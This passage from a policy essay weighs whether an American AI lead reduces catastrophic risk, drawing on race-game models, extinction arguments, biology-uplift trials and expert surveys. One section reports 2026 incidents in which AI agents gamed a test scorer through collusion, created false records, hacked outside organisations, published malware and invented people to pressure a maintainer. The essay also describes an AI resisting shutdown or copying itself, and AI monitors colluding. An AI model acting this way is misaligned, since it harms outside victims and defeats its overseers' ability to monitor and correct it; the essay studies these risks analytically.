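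Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in no country's interest, but their illustrative payoffs show only that a country gains nothing by starting a race. If its rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. The two authors take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, and they note that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. Someone who thinks it hardly matters who holds the capability would reject the payoffs of 1 and 0, because they make losing to a rival worse than joining a dangerous race.

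### The claim that any superintelligence would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. If they are right, an American lead in building it is worth nothing. Their conclusion needs all of these assumptions:

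- Methods like today's can produce AI able to overpower humanity.
- Training gives that AI goals its developers didn't choose and can't reliably find or correct.
- Pursuing those goals leads it to kill people or take the resources they need to live.
- Nobody can stop it once it acts.
- Developers can't learn enough from weaker systems to get the first dangerous one right.

For the second assumption, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people who use contraception. The third assumption doesn't require the AI to hate anyone, which Rendall and colleagues illustrate with Stephen Hawking's comparison to an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. They also explain that a superintelligence might be hard to turn off, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being turned off, and a very capable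 one might copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running.

To be nearly certain of the conclusion, a person has to be nearly certain of every assumption. If each of the five had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be 59%. That would still be an enormous risk, but it would leave a 41% chance that it mattered who owned the AI. Yudkowsky has long objected to calculations like this, because breaking a prediction into enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely. His objection is a good reason not to take the 59% literally.

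The last assumption is probably the most important for policy. Amodei wants a slowdown partly because current models can teach researchers a lot, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from systems too weak to kill us will apply to one that could. Nobody can safely test whether they will. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which found that the evidence didn't justify extreme confidence either that power-seeking AI was a large threat to human survival or that it was no threat.

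### When agents went beyond their tasks in 2026

Three investigations in the summer of 2026 provide the best evidence so far of how current systems behave when they go beyond their instructions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, an American company that runs a site where developers share models and data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in one of its own hacking tests acted against real people and organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers three break-ins that Anthropic found when it searched its past tests.

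| Investigators | What they examined | Agents or runs involved | Outsiders affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, almost all from 7 to 13 July | About 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack | Hugging Face |
| UK AISI | 122 runs of seven models | 10 runs, with 19 unsanctioned actions | Users of the code-sharing site GitHub and others, with no real-world harm found |
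| Anthropic | 141,006 runs | 6 runs | 3 organisations breached |

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, and each agent was supposed to work separately, but one set up an unauthorised message board and others used it to cheat together. Greenblatt (2026), who summarised the investigation under the same title, describes the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of this cheating. The most common reason agents gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false records that agents had created, though the examples the investigators saw were easy to spot and agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

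OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that the agents were attacking Hugging Face. This is perhaps the most worrying finding, because a developer can't restrain behaviour it hasn't noticed.

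In UK AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, and had not specifically told them not to contact real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

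In Anthropic's tests, the prompt wrongly told three models that they had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The models therefore treated real organisations as part of the exercise, but they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, talked itself out of it, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest, an internal research model, broke into one organisation but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

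These reports don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about one in 12 of UK AISI's runs, while break-ins occurred in about one in 23,500 of Anthropic's. The two organisations counted different things and gave the models different levels of access. UK AISI's runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, mostly in a single sustained effort.

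### What the incidents show

The incidents support a limited version of the claim that capability can do harm whoever holds it. An American company's agents attacked another American company, and models from both OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their tasks while a friendly government was testing them. Being on the same side did not protect the victims. Similar incidents at three organisations also make it harder to blame one careless developer.

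None of the incidents was a full loss of control, because people could stop the agents. UK AISI ended every run within an hour of its security alert. The agents were also pursuing their assigned tasks, though in ways their operators had not intended. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and calls its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company has an interest in that description, but the false statement about internet access does explain much of what happened. It doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real target. Anthropic suggests that its newer models respond better, though it admits that three incidents can't establish a trend.

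The incidents show that an AI can cause harm without any grand ambition, just by trying to get a good test score. They provide little evidence about whether superintelligence would seek power or whether people could stop it, because the agents had narrow aims and Anthropic's models got in using basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for the forecast, so the time frame is best treated as his judgement.

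The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. Companies do benefit when people think their models are powerful. But UK AISI has no model to sell, and its report is embarrassing for the institute, which admits it didn't reconsider the risks of internet access quickly enough.

### How a lead's capability reaches small groups

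AI can also do harm by following a malicious person's instructions. Few criminals or terrorists could train a frontier model, but they don't need to, because when a government or company builds a capability to get ahead of a rival, everyone else usually has a way to get it a few months later.

Open-weight models are the most direct way a dangerous capability could do harm whichever country reaches it first. If they stay six months behind the best closed models, anyone can download the capability six months after a country reaches it, so reaching it a year earlier also makes it public a year earlier. Secrecy can lengthen the lag only if companies can prevent theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which AI companies are at level two or three, and they doubt that companies could reach even level four within a few months. Only level five would withstand the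 most determined operations by a well-resourced state.

People can gain unauthorised access to a model without stealing its parameters. Within days of Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reportedly got into it through a contractor's system (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). Anthropic said it was investigating. More efficient methods also steadily reduce the compute needed to build a system as good as an older one, so chip controls become less effective against small groups.

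These routes take time, which helps if defenders use it to prepare. But speeding up the leader makes those preparations more urgent without giving defenders more time, unless the leader also slows the spread.

### Whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology

Biology is the main worry about misuse because a pathogen could spread far beyond the group that made it. How much AI adds to this risk depends mainly on whether it gives people abilities they couldn't get from internet searches.

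Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do these. The models' safety filters were off, and the researchers judging the results did not know who had used AI.

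Four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). AI made no statistically significant difference to success on any single task. Growing cells came closest to a significant difference, with 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeding. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which suggests that AI helped them more with getting started than with finishing. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

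This is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn beginners into capable virologists. It is weaker evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A doubling falls within that range, but a tenfold increase is very unlikely.

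AI helps beginners far more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the beginners weren't using the models' full capability.

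The two studies are consistent if handling cells and equipment is now a larger obstacle than knowing what to do, since AI can describe a technique but a person still has to carry it out. Better models might reduce that obstacle by correcting mistakes from photographs, and automated laboratories might remove the need for manual skill. The trial's models are more than a year old, and its participants were mostly undergraduates. A determined group with one trained biologist might get more from AI, because a biologist would notice more of its errors.

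The number of people who try matters as well as their chance of success. If AI increased the success rate by a factor of 1.4 and led five times as many people to try, the expected number of successes would be seven times as high. The trial could measure only the change in success rate.

### Accidents in systems that people depend on

A mistake in a widely used system can cause a disaster even when the system follows its operators' instructions and nobody misuses it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

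AI could make such failures larger if many organisations depend on a few models. Suppose 20 banks use 20 different AI systems, each with a 1% chance of a serious fault on any day. If the faults are independent, there is almost no chance that a fault will hit every bank on the same day. If all 20 banks use the same system, the chance is 1%. A bank can't remove this danger just by choosing a supplier from its own country, because that supplier may use the same software as others or have built its model on someone else's.

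Mythos 5's malicious software is a small example. One of the 15 systems that ran it belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted or identified beforehand. The company's scanner automatically installed new software to check it for threats. Mythos 5 then used passwords stolen from the company to get further into its systems.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum develop this worry with two slower catastrophes. In one, AI causes disruptions faster than institutions can recover from them, until several institutions fail together. In the other, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because competitors who do so are faster or cheaper. Each step might be sensible, and each system might follow its instructions, but people could eventually no longer know how to run things without AI. These catastrophes are harder to predict than a takeover because they have no clear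 beginning, and there is less direct evidence for them. Institutions might also adapt, as they have to earlier technologies, especially if they keep backups and practise working without AI.

### Developers' ratings and the defence

Developers often rate the risk of catastrophe from their current models as low. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic published a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the rating, though it disputed some of the reasoning. That review makes the rating more credible than Anthropic's word alone. The incidents of 2026 don't refute the rating, because they involved newer models and were not catastrophes.

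But a developer's rating can only be as good as its knowledge of what its models are doing. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and the company found it in July only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed the break-in.

Outside checks still depend heavily on the developer's cooperation. Wijk and colleagues reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so, and Greenblatt says they took no payment. But OpenAI chose the dates and subject of the investigation. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Both were outside the investigators' remit, as was whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*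 lists what METR thinks a full inquiry would need, including the ability to run the models, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour.

More capable AI can also reduce these dangers. Mythos Preview helped developers fix security flaws, and UK AISI used both automated scanning and experts to search its test records for other misbehaviour. When Mythos 5 published its malicious software on a public registry, the registry removed it automatically after about an hour. Defenders can share such tools across borders.

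How much this helps depends on the danger. A company can sometimes fix a software flaw in a day, but testing and manufacturing a vaccine usually takes months. AI systems that supervise other AI may also share the faults of the systems they watch. The OpenAI agents cooperated to fool an automatic scorer, so a developer can't assume that one copy of a model will report another. Human checks stopped the worst outcomes in UK AISI's test, but the institute says the margin was narrow in several cases.

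### How far experts disagree

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers on these questions, collecting answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the question's wording. According to Rendall and colleagues, 40% also thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043, though this figure doesn't measure whether they expected people to lose control of it.

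The answers weren't entirely consistent. A separate group of respondents, asked only about extinction or loss of power caused by people's inability to control AI, gave a median estimate of 10%. That is twice the median for all causes, though the risk from one cause can't exceed the risk from all causes combined. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part. The survey is therefore better evidence that serious concern is common among AI researchers than that the true risk is 5%.

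Other forecasters are much less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Their claim isn't directly comparable with the tournament's figures, which include the possibility that nobody builds it this century.

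Both groups in the tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust confident predictions that dangerous capability is far away, but it doesn't show that either group also underestimated how well people would control that capability.

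## How the size of the gap changes the risks each side takes

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead of China think a longer lead would also make AI safer. When two competitors are level, each fears that it will lose the race if it spends a month on safety, so both neglect safety. A competitor that is far ahead can spend the month and keep its lead. If this reasoning is right, a government could reduce excess capability by widening the gap, and Anthropic has a real safety reason for wanting to avoid a close race, even though avoiding one suits its business.

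No two countries have ever raced to build superintelligence, so most of the evidence comes from game theory models of what rational competitors would do under stated assumptions. These models can't predict what the US or China will do, but they show which assumptions each conclusion depends on. In most of them, a close race is dangerous. A wide gap makes the leader careful in some models but not in others, and in some it makes the laggard reckless.

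### Why a close race is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and many later models start from it. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster.

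A team gets 1 if it builds the AI safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - E$ if another team builds it safely. $E$ stands for enmity. At 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at 1 they think losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by $G$. If the leader chooses safety level $s$, the second team can win only by cutting its own level below $s - G$. It would then get slightly less than $s - G$, whereas it gets $s(1 - E)$ by letting the leader win. It has no reason to cut as long as $s(1 - E)$ is at least $s - G$, which means

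$$s \le \frac{G}{E}.$$

The leader therefore takes precautions up to $G/E$, or every precaution if its lead is larger than $E$.

In this model, the effect of a lead depends on its size relative to the delay from taking every precaution. Suppose that delay is a year. A developer six months ahead of a bitter enemy ($E = 1$) takes half the precautions and runs a 50% risk of disaster. It would take all of them with a one-year lead and none with no lead. If enmity falls to 0.5, a six-month lead is enough for full safety, so halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead.

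This model gives the clearest support for the claim that rivals take less care when they are close, but it exaggerates the effect. In the model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, so bitter enemies have nothing to lose by racing. When they are exactly level, the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain. The second team also never wins when capabilities are public, so only the leader's precautions matter.

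Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams often take more risks when they know more. For two bitter enemies whose capabilities could each be anywhere from 0 to 2, the paper's formulas give a risk of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. If a team doesn't know where it stands, cutting a precaution has only a modest chance of changing who wins, and it adds to the risk whenever the team would have won anyway. A team that knows it is barely ahead can be sure that the precaution affects who wins.

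Information can also lead competitors to take fewer risks, because they may discover that they are far apart. In this example, the harm from near ties outweighs the benefit of wide gaps. But when enmity is low and precautions matter much more than skill, it is safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

### When catastrophe is worse than losing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the assumption that catastrophe can't be worse than defeat. In their model, two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Pausing slows a country down but doesn't take it out of the contest, so it can still win. A winner that paused is certain to keep control, while a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing it. Four variables decide what each country does:

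- the capability gap
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing)
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, $C$, where a safe win is worth 1
- technological uncertainty, which makes it less certain that the stronger country wins

The paper's 15% is a judgement based partly on the 2023 survey of AI researchers and partly on an older survey, which put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. An opinion article by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express wrongly calls the 15% a survey median.

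The countries can end up in four situations. In "Safe Harmony" both pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each pauses if it expects the other to, and races otherwise. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The effect of the gap is easiest to see when the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. Racing alone then multiplies a country's odds of winning by about 4.5. Let $p$ be its chance of winning if both countries pause, and $p_R$ its chance if it alone races. Pausing is worth $p$. Racing is worth $p_R(0.85 - 0.15C)$, because the country risks catastrophe only if it wins. It therefore races against a pausing rival if

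$$C < \frac{0.85 - p/p_R}{0.15}.$$

When its rival pauses, a side that starts out equal can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing, which puts its threshold at 1.6. A laggard can raise its chance from 10% to 33% and has a threshold of 3.7. A leader with a 90% chance can reach only about 98%, so it never races in this case. Combining these results with the paper's thresholds for a rival that races gives the following outcomes.

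| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Equal chances | Chances of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.0 to 1.6 | Both race | Only the laggard races |
| 1.6 to 3.7 | Both race or both pause | Only the laggard races |
| 3.7 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

The overall risk of catastrophe is 15% if both countries race and zero if both pause. If only the laggard races, it wins a third of the time and loses control in 15% of those cases, so the risk is 5%. A wide gap is therefore usually safer than a close race. But if $C$ is between 1.6 and 3.7 and two equal countries would trust each other enough to pause, widening the gap raises the risk from zero to 5%, because the laggard starts to race.

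Sinha calls Amodei's essay "a Subversion document" because Amodei expects China to keep going and wants export controls to stop it from overtaking. Sinha objects that in this model the laggard, here China, stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. He is right about the laggard's motives. In the model, if tighter controls cut the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 1%, its threshold rises from 3.7 to 4.1, so it becomes slightly more willing to race. But even if it raced, it would then win only about 4% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 5% to under 1%.

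That conclusion depends on the race ending when one side wins. Roussel and colleagues admit that the losing country might carry on and build its own superintelligence. If the winner couldn't stop it, the loser's carelessness would matter however far behind it was.

A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier at any gap. Cutting it from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for equal rivals from 1.6 to 0.8, so a less severe catastrophe is enough for both to consider pausing. Sinha points out that American officials instead assume a large advantage, and quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the model, that assumption sets the winner's advantage at its maximum, where a pause is hardest to sustain.

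The paper also argues that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a pause more likely. Most of its evidence for this is open letters, polls and safety institutes from 2023 to 2025. Public worry is weak evidence of how a government weighs catastrophe against defeat, and President Trump has since revoked the Biden order on AI safety that the paper cites. Two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which is campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. Their interest differs from a company's, but it is still a reason to check the paper's assumptions. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

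### If the danger comes from racing itself

Catastrophe might not depend on who wins. A country's AI agents could escape during training even if its rival later finished first. A simpler example, not taken from these papers, shows how much this matters. In it, losing is worth 0, winning is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth $-C$. If a country races, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe whoever would have won.

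Suppose that racing alone lifts a country from a 0.5 chance of winning to 0.8 when the two are level. Racing is worth $0.85 \times 0.8 - 0.15C$ and holding back is worth 0.5, so the country races if

$$C < \frac{0.85 \times 0.8 - 0.5}{0.15} = 1.2.$$

The table gives the same calculation for a leader and a laggard separated by a wide gap. The last column repeats it for a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%.

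| Country | Chance of winning if it holds back | Chance if it alone races | Races below this *C* (15% risk) | Races below this *C* (1% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 29 |
| Far ahead | 0.90 | 0.95 | Never races | 4 |
| Far behind | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.03 | 20 |

At a 15% risk, the leader gains too little to race at any $C$. Even if catastrophe were no worse than losing, racing would lower its chance of a safe win from 0.90 to 0.81. The laggard's threshold falls only slightly, from 1.2 to 1.03. In the Leuven model that threshold more than doubles, because a laggard that races and loses creates no risk. Here, the laggard creates the full risk of racing even if it loses, and its chance of winning is small.

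In this example, a wide gap gives the leader a reason to be careful but has little effect on the laggard, and if the laggard races anyway, the risk is still 15%. Neither threshold is very high, though. A value of 1.2 means that moving from defeat to catastrophe is 1.2 times as bad as moving from victory to defeat, and most people would surely say that human extinction is worse than that.

The last column shows that a lead makes a country careful only if it takes the danger seriously. A leader that puts the risk at 1% races, however large its lead, unless it thinks catastrophe is more than four times as bad as defeat. The forecasters whose estimates of extinction risk ranged from under 1% to 5% would therefore give a leading government very different advice, even if they agreed on the size of the gap.

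### Why a worse catastrophe might deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, argues that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. Two countries are close to deploying AI that matches human abilities. The first to deploy pays a cost $I$ and, with probability $a$, gets a safe system worth $V$. With probability $1 - a$ there is a catastrophe that costs each country $C$. In the simplest version, where the winner takes everything,

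$$\text{leader} = aV - (1-a)C - I, \qquad \text{follower} = -(1-a)C.$$

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Going first is better whenever $aV$ is greater than $I$.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the chance of a safe system is 50% and catastrophe costs 1,000. The leader expects to lose 460 and the follower expects to lose 500. Each country would rather go first, even though both would be far better off if neither deployed. If catastrophe cost a million, going first would still be better by 40.

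Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 20 to 1,020. A worse catastrophe doesn't change the decision, but makes it a mistake over a wider range of prizes. For instance, doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the upper limit to 2,020.

Unlike the others, this result assumes that waiting doesn't make a country any safer, because if it doesn't deploy, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that refrains from attacking survives as long as its enemy also refrains.

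In the simpler example above, the decision to race depends on whether a country's own racing adds to the risk. Suppose the rival is already racing, so that the country has a 0.2 chance of winning if it holds back and a 0.5 chance if it races too. If the risk is 15% whether or not it races, the country compares $0.85 \times 0.5 - 0.15C$ with $0.85 \times 0.2 - 0.15C$ and races at any $C$. If each racing country adds its own 15% risk, the total is about 28% when both race, and the country races only if $C$ is below 1.5. Roussel and colleagues' model falls between these two cases. In it, pausing against an equally matched rival that races cuts the risk from 15% to about 12%, so the risk of catastrophe can deter a country from racing only if $C$ is above 8.9.

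Tan's assumption fits the last weeks of a close race, when both countries can deploy and neither can stop the other. It fits the current situation less well because Chinese companies learn from American models, so American restraint would probably slow China too, which would reduce the total risk. Tan's payoffs also compare leading with following at a single moment, although Tan assumes that more time for safety research raises $a$. A leader with a reliable head start can use that time for safety research before its rival can deploy.

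Tan accepts that if monitoring shows the laggard will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can go back to weighing benefits against risks. But a wide gap could still be dangerous at the end of the race, because a laggard that sees the leader about to win may rush out an unsafe system as a last resort.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), suggests that a laggard won't necessarily rush to use a risky technology. In their model, a laggard that is weak, or whose rival is only moderately hostile, waits until it catches up, because using the technology early would expose it to the risk without making up enough ground. Whether China would take that risk from far behind therefore depends on how capable it is and how much it fears losing, as well as on the size of the gap.

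Believing that one's own system is safer increases the danger, because it gives a country more reason to rush. Both sides can believe this, although at least one of them must be wrong. If a country thinks its system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has only 50%, deploying first seems to cut the risk by ten percentage points. If catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, that adds 100 to the value of going first, and a larger loss would add more. A developer that sincerely fears catastrophe could therefore have the strongest reason to hurry.

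Tan argues that competition already erodes safety, citing OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband the team it had set up to control superintelligence, after the team's leaders resigned. This fits the theory, but a company can close a team for many reasons, and nobody can tell what OpenAI would have done with a longer lead.

### Racing and pacing over time

In the models so far, each country makes one choice, but Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change their development speed at any moment. Besides the gap, $G$, and the excess, $D$, their model uses three rates. The safe level rises at speed $g$, which is slower than a firm's full development speed. A firm's profits grow at a proportional rate $\alpha$ as its own capability rises and shrink at a smaller rate $\beta$ as its rival's rises.

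In what the paper calls the racing strategy, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader advances to some distance above the safe level, then waits for either its rival or the safe level to catch up. Once the firms are even, they pause until the safe level reaches them, then advance together at speed $g$. If the safe level is too far behind, the leader never pauses, because it would lose too much by waiting.

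Which strategy can last depends on how dangerous racing is, measured by $\lambda$, the average risk of disaster per unit of time that a race starting from the safe level would bring.

| Risk from racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| $\lambda$ below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Only racing |
| $\lambda$ between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| $\lambda$ above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Only pacing |

The lower limit is the growth in profits that the firms give up when both slow down. If the risk is smaller than that, they would rather race. The upper limit is what one firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. When the risk is between the limits, both firms would do better if both slowed down, but each races if it expects the other to race.

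*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which presented an earlier model in July, quotes Demis Hassabis at the World Economic Forum in January. Asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Executives risk little by endorsing a pause that depends on a condition nobody expects to be met, so these statements are only modest evidence of what the companies would do.

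The September model implies that, in the middle range, a wide lead can make the leader less willing to slow down, though the paper doesn't state this. The leader's reward for slowing down is that the rival eventually slows down too, but only after catching up. With a wider gap, the leader waits longer for this reward and gives up more of its lead.

One of the paper's numerical examples sets $\alpha$ to 2, $\beta$ to 1, $g$ to 0.5 and $\lambda$ to 0.9. If the risk is the same at any distance above the safe level, a leader at the safe level expects about 0.345 from racing for each unit of its current profits. With a lead of 0.1, where 1 is what a racing firm gains in one unit of time, it expects about 0.370 from slowing down, so it slows. With a lead of more than about 0.29, it expects less from slowing than from racing, so it races. The figures are invented, but they show that a comfortable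 lead doesn't always make a leader slow down. When the risk is above the upper limit, a leader at the safe level slows down whatever its lead.

Hidden capabilities also make pacing harder. If a firm's rival can see a new model only when the firm releases it, after a delay of $L$, the firm can race in secret for that long and build a lead of $L(1-g)$. With a six-month delay and $g$ at 0.2, the secret lead would be almost five months. In the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. If the risk is very low, the firms won't pace even with no delay, and if it is high enough, they can pace despite any delay. Such delays already occur, since American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months.

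This differs from the 2013 model's finding that teams take more risks when they know more, because the teams in that model choose only once. They can use information about a rival only to judge how much to cut back on safety. Firms that compete repeatedly can also use it to check that the rival is holding back, and to start racing if it isn't.

The July model supports this. If firms notice immediately that a rival has stopped, the frontier can't go past a certain point, but if they notice very late, they may race until disaster is certain. Every possible outcome is also a race to disaster if each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is the kind that never stops. American officials who say China will never pause are describing that kind of rival, and if they convince each other, the belief could produce the race they expect.

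Both models describe companies, and they fit countries imperfectly. In the September model, a disaster harms a firm only by ending its profits, so a government that cared about its citizens would find pacing easier to sustain than a firm would. But governments can bomb each other's data centres, and a government that fears an attack has reasons to hurry that no company has.

### How much safety a lead can buy

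The definitions in the September model also show how long a leader can afford to stop. If the leader stops and the follower races at full speed, the gap closes at a rate of 1, so a lead of $G$ lasts for $G$ units of time. During the wait, the safe level rises by $g \times G$. When the follower draws level, the remaining excess is

$$D - gG,$$

which means that the wait removes the whole excess only if

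$$G \ge \frac{D}{g}.$$

In the invented example that opens the comparison of the two dangers, safety moves at a fifth of China's speed, so $g$ is 0.2. The American lead of 10 therefore removes 2 of the 5 units of excess, and removing all 5 would take a lead of 25.

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, which is within the range of current estimates, and safety work progresses at a fifth of the speed of capability. Stopping until China catches up would remove 1.4 months' worth of excess. With a 24-month lead, it would remove almost five. If safety work went half as fast as capability, the same leads would remove 3.5 and 12 months. Nobody has measured $g$, so we can't calculate how long a lead is enough, but doubling the speed of safety work would remove as much excess as doubling the lead.

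A leader gains more safety for each month of lead it gives up by stopping fully than by slowing down. If it develops at speed $a$, the gap closes at $1 - a$, and each month of lead given up removes $(g - a)/(1 - a)$ months of excess. With $g$ at 0.2, a full stop removes 0.2 months, continuing at a tenth of full speed removes only 0.11, and continuing at a fifth removes none. This counts against Amodei's preference for slowing without stopping, unless he is right that researchers need newer models to learn how to control them, in which case $g$ would fall during a full stop.

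The United States can also wait longer than its lead. If China slowed to half speed because it had less to copy, the United States could wait twice as long. If China paused once it had caught up, both countries could wait until the excess was gone.

In the September model, the leader runs a risk during the wait for as long as any excess remains. In the July model, only pushing the frontier further creates danger, so stopping removes it at once. A lead is worth less if existing systems are dangerous, because much of the harm might happen before the leader has used its lead.

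### Whether a leader has a reason to ease off

A country that has time to be careful doesn't necessarily have a reason to use it. The models give different results for leaders mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how much a country that is already ahead gains from more capability.

In a race with a finish line, a country that is far ahead has little left to gain. If its chance of winning is already 90%, it can add at most ten percentage points. A similar effect appears in the July model when firms compete for shares of a prize. Suppose an extra unit of technology raises a firm's income at a rate equal to the share of the prize it doesn't have. Two equal firms then each gain at a rate of 50%, while a leader with 90% of the prize gains at only 10%. If the risk of going further is 30%, the equal firms continue and the leader stops.

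*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the opposite assumption. It measures a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so an extra unit of capability is worth as much to a country that is far ahead as to one that is level. This formula almost guarantees a dangerous race because it values relative capability and leaves out the harm from losing control. Still, it may describe how some security officials think.

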